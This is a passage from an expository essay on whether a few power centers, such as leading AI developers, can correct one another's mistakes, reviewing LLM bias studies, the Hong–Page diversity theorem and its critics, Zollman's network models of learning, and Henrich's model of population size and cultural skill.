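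Findings on models' loyalty to countries are the least consistent. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models from four Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 strongly favored China over Western countries, while GLM, from Zhipu AI, was mildly unfavorable to China. But in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), a newer Qwen model and three Western models all ranked the United States higher, and China lower, than a neutral reference would.

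These results suggest that comparing today's models would be a poor way to find mistakes in widely shared attitudes, and a somewhat better way to find a bad trade-off or a bad law. The five models may have reached the right verdict in all 79 undisputed scenarios, but if any verdict was wrong, disagreement among the models would not have revealed it.

### The owners behind the models

The models may be alike for reasons that don't make their owners alike. Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes for the American tilt in Chinese models. About half of the text on the internet is in English, developers everywhere train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and some may train on the output of a rival's model, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Developers can do little about the language of the internet, but they control the later stage of training, in which they adjust a model's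 behavior. *It's the humans, not the data* traces geopolitical bias to that stage, and Barmettler thinks it is also the most likely source of political agreement between models. If so, developers who wanted their models to judge more independently could probably train them to.

Leaders are harder to study, since nobody can put heads of state through a thousand test questions. There are still reasons to expect some shared judgment among the leading AI developers:

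- **Staff:** Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped to found. People who move between companies bring their assumptions along.
- **Investors:** Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. Investors in several developers may press them all for the same kind of growth.
- **Regulation:** All five leading developers belong to American companies, so the same federal government can push them in the same direction.

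Other influences could make developers act differently from one another. China requires its developers to build socialist values into their models. Haslett and colleagues found little trace of this in survey answers, but the law also gives the state a say in what those companies do. Governments with rival ideologies have reason to criticize each other's conduct. Developers also have different customers, and a company that depends on advertising may tolerate faults that would make a supplier of business software lose its contracts.

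Similar models can make their owners seem more alike than they are. Chinese models may answer a questionnaire the way Americans do even if the Chinese government doesn't share those views. But owners whose models disagree may still share an interest, as the five slave-trading powers did.

It is hard to judge from outside how independent AI leaders are. On September 12, 2026, for example, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate how fast it advances AI. Within a week, the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk had written "Dario is right". Because the three are rivals with reasons to disagree, their agreement looks like strong evidence that slowing down was wise.

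How strongly the leaders' agreement supports a slowdown depends on how they came to agree. Suppose each leader would endorse a slowdown with probability 0.7 if it were wise and 0.3 if it were not. If the odds that it was wise were even before anyone spoke, three independent endorsements would raise the probability to 93%. If Altman and Musk merely followed Amodei, the probability would be 70%, the same as after his essay alone. An observer would see three endorsements in either case. The leaders may also have reacted separately to the same events, in which case their agreement is only as good as that shared evidence.

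Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented, implying on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, but his dissent doesn't show who was right either. It would help to know what each leader had concluded in private before the essay appeared, and what each was willing to give up. Altman did promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is stronger evidence of his views than a post because keeping the promise would require OpenAI to give something up.

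## Diversity and what the theorems about it prove

People who think differently can help a group because their errors may cancel out when the group averages its guesses, and because one of them may see a way forward when everyone else is stuck. Both benefits come from functional diversity, which Hong and Page (2004) define in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* as differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions.

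Functional diversity differs from independence, which means that people's mistakes are unrelated. Two doctors who learned the same method from the same teacher may still err independently, one because she is tired and the other because he misread a chart, and doctors with quite different methods will both be wrong if the laboratory swapped the samples.

Hong and Page's mathematics covers only functional diversity, not diversity of identity, such as differences in ethnicity, gender or age. They think it plausible that identity affects how people think, but they also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. Differences in interests do not imply differences in thinking. The five slave-trading powers of 1750 were rivals, yet their governments thought about slavery in much the same way. Conversely, two engineers in one firm can share every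 goal and still disagree about how to reach it.

### When errors cancel

Suppose that n people guess a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their guesses s₁ to sₙ and the average guess c. Each person's error splits into two parts:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Now square both sides and average over the group. The cross term, 2(c − θ) times the average of (sᵢ − c), is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

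(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

In words, the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. This is the diversity prediction theorem. Here it is at work with a true value of 10:

| Guesses | Average guess | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 18 | 12 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
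| 14, 16 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 14, 16, 30 | 20 | 150.7 | 50.7 | 100 |
| 14, 16, 2 | 10.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 0.4 |

The guesses of 6 and 18 are worse on average than those of 14 and 16, but they fall on opposite sides of the truth, so most of the error cancels when they are averaged. The guesses of 14 and 16 are both too high, so their errors don't cancel, and their average is less accurate than the guess of 14 alone, which has a squared error of 16.

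Variance is never negative, so the squared error of a group of any size is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But the theorem is an identity, true of any list of numbers, so a group can't use it to decide whom to add. In the last two rows, a third person joins the pair who guessed 14 and 16. A guess of 30 raises the variance from 1 to about 51 and quadruples the group's squared error. A guess of 2 is also worse than either original guess, but it nearly eliminates the group's error because it falls on the other side of the truth.

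The political theorist Hélène Landemore wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that diversity and average ability are both calculated from the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. In one of his examples, the variance of the guesses, which measures diversity, more than triples while the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. The group's error also can't exceed the average individual error, so making the members accurate enough is certain to reduce it, but increasing the variance by any amount is not.

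### Searching a ring

Averaging works for estimates, but designing an engine or drafting a law is more like a search. Hong and Page's model of search has 2,000 points on a ring, each representing a possible solution. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100 that represents how good the solution is.

A problem solver, or agent, is a list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12. Order matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 agents. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. From its current point, it then does the same for four steps ahead, then eleven, then one again, and it stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points.

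Groups work as a relay. One agent searches until it is stuck, the next starts from there, and they keep taking turns until no member can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared the agents with the highest individual scores with agents drawn at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials:

| Group | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
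| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group won in all three settings, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". However, the agents differed little in individual ability. In a typical run with steps up to 12, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Groups of the best agents lose because their members duplicate one another. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine. On one ring, all nine of the best agents used the steps 4 and 12, and the group had only five different step sizes. Random groups cover far more step sizes. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that groups of ten random agents had all twelve step sizes in nearly half of the runs, so those groups could try every move the model allows.

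Small groups don't have this advantage. A given step size is missing from one random agent's list with probability 0.75, and from all n lists with probability 0.75ⁿ. A random group of n agents therefore has 12 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) different step sizes on average, or 11.3 for ten agents, 9.2 for five and 5.3 for two.

### The theorem and its premises

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as an explanation of the experiment. Its premises, including some that critics later made explicit, are as follows:

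- Everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same way, and one outcome is best (a demanding premise wherever people disagree about values).
- Every agent is competent, in the sense that it never exchanges an outcome for a worse one.
- No agent always finds the best outcome alone, and a single agent has the highest average score.
- For every outcome short of the best, at least one agent can improve on it.
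- Agents take turns, and the group stops only where all its members are stuck. Several copies of one agent achieve no more than a single copy.
- The pool can supply any number of copies of each agent, and both the pool and the group can be as large as necessary.

If all this holds, then with probability 1 there is a group size N₁ and a larger pool size N for which N₁ agents drawn at random do better than the best N₁ agents in a pool of N.

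The first part of the proof shows that a large enough random group will almost certainly reach the best outcome. At least one kind of agent can improve on any other outcome, and each draw picks that kind with at least some positive probability m. A random agent is therefore stuck at that outcome with probability at most 1 − m, and all n members of a random group are stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If there are K outcomes, the chance that the group is stuck at any of the wrong ones is at most (K − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The second part concerns a group of the best agents. In a very large pool, these are all copies of the single best agent, so together they do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails to reach the best outcome.

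Romaniega gives a small example with four outcomes, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and three agents. Agent A can get from ¼ to ½ and from ¾ to 1, but is stuck at ½. Agent B can only get from ½ to ¾, and agent C only from ¼ to ½. Averaged over the four starting points, A scores 12/16 and the other two score 11/16 each. A and B together always reach the best outcome, since B gets A past ½. B and C together average 13/16, so Romaniega's statement that no group without A can outperform A is a slip.

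### Groups of two or five

The theorem guarantees that some group size works, but not that any particular size does. In Romaniega's example, only a group containing both A and B is sure to reach the best outcome. If each draw is equally likely to pick A, B or C, a group of two contains both A and B 22% of the time, a group of five 74%, and a group of ten 97%. A group of two also has a 22% chance of being two copies of B or two copies of C, and then it does worse than A alone.

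The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, uses a die to show how large the numbers can get. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every agent, so this random group will succeed. Another 10,000 throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best agent, which make up the "best" fifty. With a group of five, the argument fails at its first step, because five throws can't include all six agents.

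Hong and Page acknowledge that the random group has to be large, since the members of a small one may all get stuck in the same places. Page later wrote that the best ten from a pool of only fifteen should beat a random ten, because in such a small pool the best will necessarily be diverse. Two leading states or five leading AI developers are a more extreme case, because they are the whole pool, so the best group and a random group would have the same members.

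Two or five powers may still complement one another, as A and B do, if each can improve matters where the others are stuck. The theorem assumes that someone always can, but that assumption may not hold for a handful of real powers with similar outlooks.

### Objections to the theorem

Thompson showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page first stated it. Their version required only that, for each outcome short of the best, some agent would move away from it. If two mediocre outcomes are equally good, agents can satisfy this requirement by moving back and forth between them forever.

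Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's objections "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though he valued her discussion of randomization. In a passage quoted by Romaniega, Kuehn argues that a simple tie-breaking rule would solve the problem, as it does for a shopper who likes apples and oranges equally. Romaniega replies that such a rule chooses one of the two mediocre outcomes and never leads to the better third one. Thompson is right about the error, but it is easy to repair by ruling out ties or by requiring that some agent make an actual improvement, as the list of premises above does.

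Thompson also calls the repaired theorem trivial, and that objection is harder to answer. The premises already imply that all the agents together always succeed and that the best agent sometimes fails. The random draws only ensure that one group contains every agent it needs and that the other consists entirely of copies of the best agent. Romaniega remarks that on these assumptions a million Einsteins are no better than one. As Thompson points out, ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide the work.

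The repaired theorem is still true despite these objections, but it doesn't compare ordinary people who think differently with a team of experts who also differ among themselves. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads the results more modestly, as showing that "choose the best individuals" isn't a conceptual truth about forming teams, and that reading survives the objections.

### Objections to the experiment

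The theorem doesn't explain the experiment very well either. It assumes that someone in the group can always improve. But if a group reaches the second-highest point on the ring, every agent is stuck there unless the highest point is among the next twelve, which happens only about 0.6% of the time on a ring of 2,000 points. Grim and colleagues see the result as robust because random groups won 97.6% of their 1,000 runs even though the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

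Thompson argues that the random groups win because they are random, not because they are diverse. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity, they did worse than the median random group. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the diversity interpretation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, instead built groups that repeated as few step sizes as possible, and these beat random groups throughout. The advantage seems to come from covering more of the possible step sizes. Random groups do this fairly well, but deliberately chosen groups can do it better.

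Grim and colleagues object that the best agents in the experiment aren't experts. Because the values on the ring are random, an agent that does well on one ring has just been lucky. The correlation between agents' scores on one random ring and their scores on another was only 0.16. Grim and colleagues then smoothed the rings by giving random values to only some of the points and connecting them with slopes. When the random values were about two points apart on average, the correlation rose to 0.96, so success on one ring now predicted success on another.

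On smoother rings, groups of the best agents began to beat random groups. With groups of nine and steps up to 12, this happened once the random values were spaced about four points apart, though the lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing of six, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random groups regained the lead when agents had more step sizes to choose from. At a spacing of eight, they were ahead once the steps went up to 24 or more.

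How the group works together also matters. Grim and colleagues tested a tournament, in which all members search at once and then start again from the highest point anyone has found. Groups that mixed the best agents with random ones did better than groups of either kind alone, and the strongest groups of nine had three or four of the best agents. In both the relay and the tournament, the best agents did relatively better in smaller groups.

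Reijula and Kuorikoski found much the same when they changed the task so that skill could help. They added a staircase of rising values to the random ring, and agents could climb it only with the right combination of steps. The best agents had a clear advantage when the staircase required few different steps and the group was small, but randomly chosen agents did slightly better when it required many and the group was large. They conclude that diversity may well beat ability in many real settings, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

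Political problems probably have some structure that people can learn from experience. An official who has managed one famine is likely to manage the next one better. If so, the smoother rings resemble political problems more closely, and in a group of two or five, each member's competence may matter more than how much the members differ. The models are far too simple to settle this, but they don't support the opposite view.

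### From diversity to numbers

Landemore used the Hong–Page results to argue for democracy. Her argument has three steps:

1. Cognitive diversity, meaning that people interpret the world with different models, does more for a group's problem-solving than the ability of its individual members.
2. Nobody knows in advance which problems a political community will face, so nobody knows whose way of thinking it will need.
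3. The cheapest way to obtain enough diversity is therefore to include everyone.

She concludes that, under the right conditions, including everyone makes a group more likely to find good answers, and she calls this "Numbers Trump Ability." Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, are among those who criticize this use of the Hong–Page results.

Romaniega objects mainly to step 1. The theorem assumes that every agent is competent, so it can't show that diversity matters more than competence. To show how much depends on this assumption, he proves a rival theorem, "Ability trumps diversity". In it, one member of a very diverse group makes one outcome worse, and the group stops whenever one member undoes another's move. This group sometimes stops before reaching the best outcome, while a less diverse group whose members never make an outcome worse always reaches it.

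Romaniega doesn't claim that his theorem describes society. The theorem counts against diversity less than its name suggests, because the able group still contains someone who can improve on every outcome short of the best. It does show that one harmful contribution can reverse the result if the group cannot reject it.

Landemore argues that adding an uninformed voice to a deliberation will at most delay the conclusion, because discussion filters out bad reasoning. That may be true of some discussions, but the Hong–Page theorem can't support it, since no agent in the theorem ever makes a bad suggestion that the others have to filter out. Romaniega also points out that a large enough group that meets the theorem's premises always agrees on the best outcome. Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity, so she can't consistently hold that it meets those premises.

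Uncertainty about future problems also supports Landemore less than step 2 suggests. Without knowing which problems will come, nobody can know who will be competent to deal with them, and some of the people included may hinder the group. Romaniega concludes that a corrected version of the argument would include only people above some threshold of ability, which would be a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. But he doesn't think the Hong–Page theorems are informative enough to justify epistocracy.

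A better argument for including everyone doesn't depend on the theorem. Somebody has to set the threshold, and people who share a mistake may set it where it excludes those who can see the mistake. The Germantown Quakers would probably have failed a test of sound political judgment written by any of the five slave-trading governments.

Even if Landemore's argument succeeds, it concerns how many people take part in a decision, not how many power centers there are.

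## How closely separate groups should be connected

Different ways of thinking help a group only while somebody still acts on them. If every member hears every result immediately, a run of bad luck can turn all of them away from the better of two options, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would show it is better. The risk of this failure, called premature convergence, depends partly on how closely the members are connected.

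In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009) thinks that one study of stomach ulcers was too influential, and that the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had read it. He doesn't blame anyone for dishonesty or carelessness. Around 1900, doctors had some evidence that bacteria caused ulcers and some that excess acid did. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but most researchers believed him and turned to acid. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports successfully, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. The bacterial theory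 recovered only after Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 and his colleague Barry Marshall drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself.

Political mistakes can persist for the same reason. A country that has never let women vote has no evidence of its own about what happens when they do.

### Zollman's model

In an earlier paper, Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, had adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows:

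1. There are two options. Everyone knows how often the old one succeeds. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. In the simulations it is better.
2. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new option is better.
3. In each round, every agent uses the option it currently believes is best. Only agents whose belief is above one half try the new option, and using the old one teaches nobody anything about the new one.
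4. Agents see their own results and those of their neighbors in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. The run ends when everyone has gone back to the old option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. Suppose both get a disappointing result. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 40/60, or two thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic one falls from 66% to 46%, and they all abandon the treatment. If the treatment is in fact better, the chance of two disappointing results is 40% × 40% = 16%. Had the most optimistic researcher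 heard only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident and would have run another test.

In the simulations, Zollman compared a ring, where each agent sees only the two agents beside it, with a fully connected network, where each agent sees all the others. Agents in the ring found the better option more often but took much longer. When the blog jweisber reproduced the result with ten agents, the fully connected network succeeded in 89% of runs and the ring in 97%.

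Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six agents. Networks with a smaller share of the possible links succeeded more often. Four of the five most accurate networks would have split in two if any one link had been removed. After a disappointing round, four times as many agents changed their minds in a fully connected group of six as in the most accurate network of that size. When only one agent was still testing the new option, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have no tester left a round later.

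### Stubborn agents

Zollman's 2009 paper describes a second way to keep both options under test, which is to make the agents stubborn. Each agent starts with an estimate of how often an option succeeds, weighted as if the agent had already seen a certain number of trials. For example, an agent might expect a treatment to work 52% of the time and then see it work in 480 of 1,000 new trials. If the original estimate has the weight of 4 trials, it falls to 48%, but if it has the weight of 7,000, it falls only to 51.5%, and the agent will keep using the treatment if the alternative works half of the time.

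With light starting weights, the ring did best, as before. With very heavy weights, the order reversed and the fully connected network did best, because stubborn agents need a lot of evidence before they give up a bad option. Combining the two remedies by putting stubborn agents on a ring worked badly. The agents often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds because too little evidence reached each of them to change their minds.

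Zollman concluded that communities benefit from transient diversity, a period in which they test several options before settling on one. If the period is too short, the community loses good options, and if it never ends, some members stay with the worse option.

### Easy problems and hard ones

In Zollman's simulations the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Each agent ran 1,000 trials per round, so chance swamped the difference, and about 46% of batches made the better option look worse. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage soon disappears as the problem gets easier:

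| Success rate of the new option | Batches of 1,000 trials that point the wrong way | Ring's lead with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | under 2 |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

The ring's lead in accuracy also shrinks when each agent collects more data per round, or when the group is large. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected network did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

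Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only when the options are close, data are scarce and the community is small. They add that nobody knows whether real communities meet these conditions. A community of two or five powers is certainly small, but whether the options are close and data are scarce depends on the mistake. A famine gives a clear signal, while the effects of a prison policy may be hard to separate from other changes in the same decade.

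Despite the criticism, the claim that transient diversity helps on hard problems still stands. Zollman accepts in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 review of the field, that diversity adds little on easy ones. But Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to secure it than cutting links, because a community with little good data needs its members to see all of it. The community could instead require more evidence before it accepts or rejects an option, or rely on members who keep trying the less promising one.

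Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had already simulated that last remedy. Their agents usually chose the option with the best record but sometimes tried the other one anyway. The ring did better when agents rarely experimented, but the fully connected network did better when they experimented often, because somebody was always gathering evidence that everyone could use. But whoever experiments bears the losses while everyone shares the benefit, so each agent has a reason to leave it to the others. Similarly, the first government to give up a profitable practice loses the profit, while rival governments can watch what happens without giving up anything.

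Close contact also protects against deception. In a model where Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added agents who only wanted to win the community over to their own view, better-connected networks did better.

### Experiments with people

People may not behave like simulated agents, which copy perfectly and never get bored. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd put 144 participants into groups of six and asked them to develop a virtual remedy against a virus. In fully connected groups, everyone could always see everyone else's solutions, while in partially connected groups, people saw only the solutions of their own subset. According to Arizona State University's *The pitfalls of knowing more*, nobody in the fully connected groups discovered the most complex remedies, but 58% of people in the partially connected groups did. People who could see everything soon copied the same successful solution,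 whereas the partially connected groups developed different solutions that they could later combine.

The 58% probably rests on fewer independent observations than it seems to. If 12 of the 24 groups were partially connected, 58% of their 72 members is about 42 people, or exactly seven groups of six. People in a group learn from one another, so the fairer comparison may be seven of those 12 groups against none of the other 12. A split that uneven would still arise by chance less than once in 200 times. But the task rewarded combining different solutions, so it favored groups that had different solutions to combine.

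Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in 2012. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem, and each person could see the results of three others. Good solutions could spread faster through some networks than through others. The faster networks did better, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem that should have favored the slower ones. (Zollman's review lists the experiment among those in which limiting information can help, which doesn't fit the experiment's main result.) *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) gives one possible explanation, which is that noisy copying preserves enough diversity for fast sharing to help on balance. Also, none of the networks was fully connected. Someone who sees the results of three of fifteen colleagues is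 still fairly isolated by Zollman's standards, so the two experiments may be compatible. If so, some links should be missing, but good solutions should still be able to reach everyone fairly soon.

Contact can also vary over time. In a 2018 study, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every round. In others, they saw them only occasionally or never. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made people explore less, so they found the best route less often. Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as groups with no contact, and their average was about as good as that of groups in constant contact.

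This result matters most for very small groups. Three people cannot form a sparse network without leaving somebody less connected than the others, but they can work apart for a while and then compare results. Similarly, four teams processed the telescope data for the first image of a black hole separately before they looked at one another's images.

Teams of AI agents seem to benefit from separation too. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that larger teams of language models writing research proposals did not reliably produce more diverse ideas, and that dense communication was one cause of premature consensus. Keeping subgroups apart made the ideas more diverse, with only modest differences in judged quality. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that they perform best with moderately sparse connections.

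### Central members

Models differ on whether a central member whom everyone listens to is a danger. Bala and Goyal found that an infinitely long line of agents was certain to find the better option until they added a "royal family" that everybody could see, whose bad luck could then mislead the whole population. But in Zollman's survey of small networks, the number of links affected success, while how unequally they were distributed did not.

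A central member can even help when the group has to pool estimates it already has, because members' choices then don't affect what evidence arrives. Suppose five people repeatedly average their own estimates with those of the people they are connected to, until they all agree. If four of them are connected only to the fifth, the central person's first estimate gets 5/13 of the weight in the final answer and each of the others' gets 2/13. This weighting is the best possible if the variance of the central person's errors is two fifths that of each other person's. Zollman states the general rule in a review that the most reliable people should have the most connections, and cites two experiments in which groups' estimates did lean toward the first guesses of well-connected people.

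If the center is no more reliable than the rest, the loss is greater in larger groups. With independent errors, the star of five has an effective number of about 4.1 instead of 5. In a star of fifty, the center still gets about a third of the weight, and the effective number falls from 50 to about 8. A dominant power surrounded by many small ones that take their opinions from it would therefore form a group with far fewer effective centers than actual ones.

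### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Groups can be in constant contact and still fail to learn from each other if they share the wrong information. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute between two old theories of combustion. One held that a burning substance releases phlogiston and should lose mass, the other that it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. Eight agents could observe only the change in mass, which could show which theory was right. Another eight could observe only how much gas the substance took up, on which the two theories agreed. When the agents told each other only what each theory led them to expect, the first eight came to favor oxygen and the other eight phlogiston. When they also told each other how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen.

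Sharing verdicts is also risky, though. Zollman's review describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag in private and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first says red, a second person who has drawn two blues and one red will also say red, because the first must have drawn at least two reds. Later announcements then add very little information, and everyone may agree on the wrong color even when their combined marbles would have given the right answer. Hallgren and colleagues' agents avoided this problem, probably because they reported degrees of confidence and kept updating them. Governments that want to learn from one another would do best to share both their conclusions and the evidence behind them.

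### Two, five and fifty centers

We can use the optimistic researcher in Zollman's example to calculate how the effect of contact depends on the number of centers. Suppose that a reform is an improvement, that every center starts out 66% confident of this, and that each trial of the reform gives a good result with probability 0.6. A center gives up once bad results outnumber good ones by two. For a lone center, the chance of ever giving up is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, or 44%, so the chance of keeping the reform is 56%.

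Centers that share all their results give up the reform together as soon as the bad results outnumber the good ones by two or more. If the centers never communicate, each decides independently, so all n of them keep the reform with probability (5/9)ⁿ. If they work separately for a long time and then compare results, a single center that has kept the reform can eventually produce enough good results to persuade the others. The reform then fails only if every center has given it up, which has probability (4/9)ⁿ.

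| Centers | All keep the reform if they share everything | If they never communicate | If they work apart and compare later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 31% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 5% | 98% |
| 50 | 94% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

Two centers that watch each other closely form a fully connected network, and in this example they do no better than one. If they don't communicate, about half of the time one keeps the reform while the other gives it up. Two centers can have only one link, so they can't be sparsely connected. They can only change how often they compare results and what they tell each other.

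Five centers have ten possible links, and a ring uses five of them. Five competing companies may find it hard to keep to so few links, since they can read each other's publications and hire each other's staff. Fifty centers have 1,225 possible links, and a ring uses 50 of them. Fifty centers could also form two blocs of 25, each fully connected inside, with a single link between them. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) calls this a "clumpy" network. It would have only about half of the possible links.

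Working apart would often turn out worse in practice than the table suggests. While the centers wait to compare results, some of them continue the worse practice and keep harming people. Comparison also requires trust. Zollman's review describes several models in which groups trust their own members more than outsiders, and all of these models can end in lasting disagreement. Two hostile states might dismiss each other's results as propaganda, and their outcomes would then be close to those in the column for centers that never communicate.

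The example also assumes that every center is inclined to try the reform. In Zollman's simulations, beliefs start at random, so a quarter of the time two agents both start below one half, and then neither ever tests the better option. As with noticing a mistake, larger groups are more likely to have a member who will act. If only one center in ten is willing to try the reform, a group of fifty will almost certainly have a willing member, but a group of two or five probably won't, and then no pattern of links can help it.

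Another drawback of separation mainly affects small groups. Derex and Boyd warn that a small, isolated population may lose knowledge it already has, so the best degree of contact probably depends on how many people each center has.

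## How many people it takes to keep and build knowledge

A society can lose knowledge without anyone deciding to give it up. Learners usually end up a little worse than the person they copy, so a craft that too few people learn gets cruder with each generation. In a larger population, somebody is more likely to surpass the teacher, by luck or experiment, and others can then learn from that person instead. *The cultural evolution of technology* states that "People don’t invent complex tools, populations do," an idea anthropologists call the collective brain.

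### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put the idea into mathematics. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined N people who each have some level of skill at a craft such as making nets. Every learner tries to copy the single best net-maker. How well they do depends on two numbers:

- α is the typical loss. The most common result of copying is a net that is worse than the master's by α.
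- β is the spread, or how much the copiers' results differ from one another.

The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, where the lucky copiers are. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then has two parts:

1. The best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best instead of the average therefore gains β ln N.
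2. Copying typically loses α, but the lucky copiers raise the average result by 0.577β, so the average loss is α − 0.577β.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows if this is positive and declines if it is negative. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the population below which skill declines:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

The number of people needed to keep a skill from declining depends only on the ratio α/β, which measures how hard the skill is to pass on. It takes about 83 people if the ratio is 5 and about 616 if it is 7, and each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number by 2.7. At a ratio of 7, each copier has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the master, so the chance that at least one of 616 copiers does so is about 43%. That is just enough to maintain the skill, because the lucky copiers sometimes surpass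 the master by a wide margin.

A fall in population can therefore make hard skills decline while easier ones keep improving. Suppose that β is 1 and the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 800. A skill with α = 5 still improves, but by 2.3 points per generation instead of 3.9. A skill with α = 8 goes from improving by 0.9 points to declining by 0.7. Reinventing the harder skill doesn't help for long, because most of a brilliant net-maker's pupils will again be worse than she was, and too few will be lucky enough to match her.

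### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these, plus hundreds of specialized tools.

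Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians once had more kinds of tools. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear, although some archaeologists think the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for a skill that is easier to learn.

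About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of European contact. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 remain after leaving out children, the old, and whichever sex didn't practice a given craft. Before rising seas cut Tasmania off, its people could also have learned from others across southern Australia.

Henrich compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to test whether a cold climate could have made the missing tools useless. The Fuegians lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

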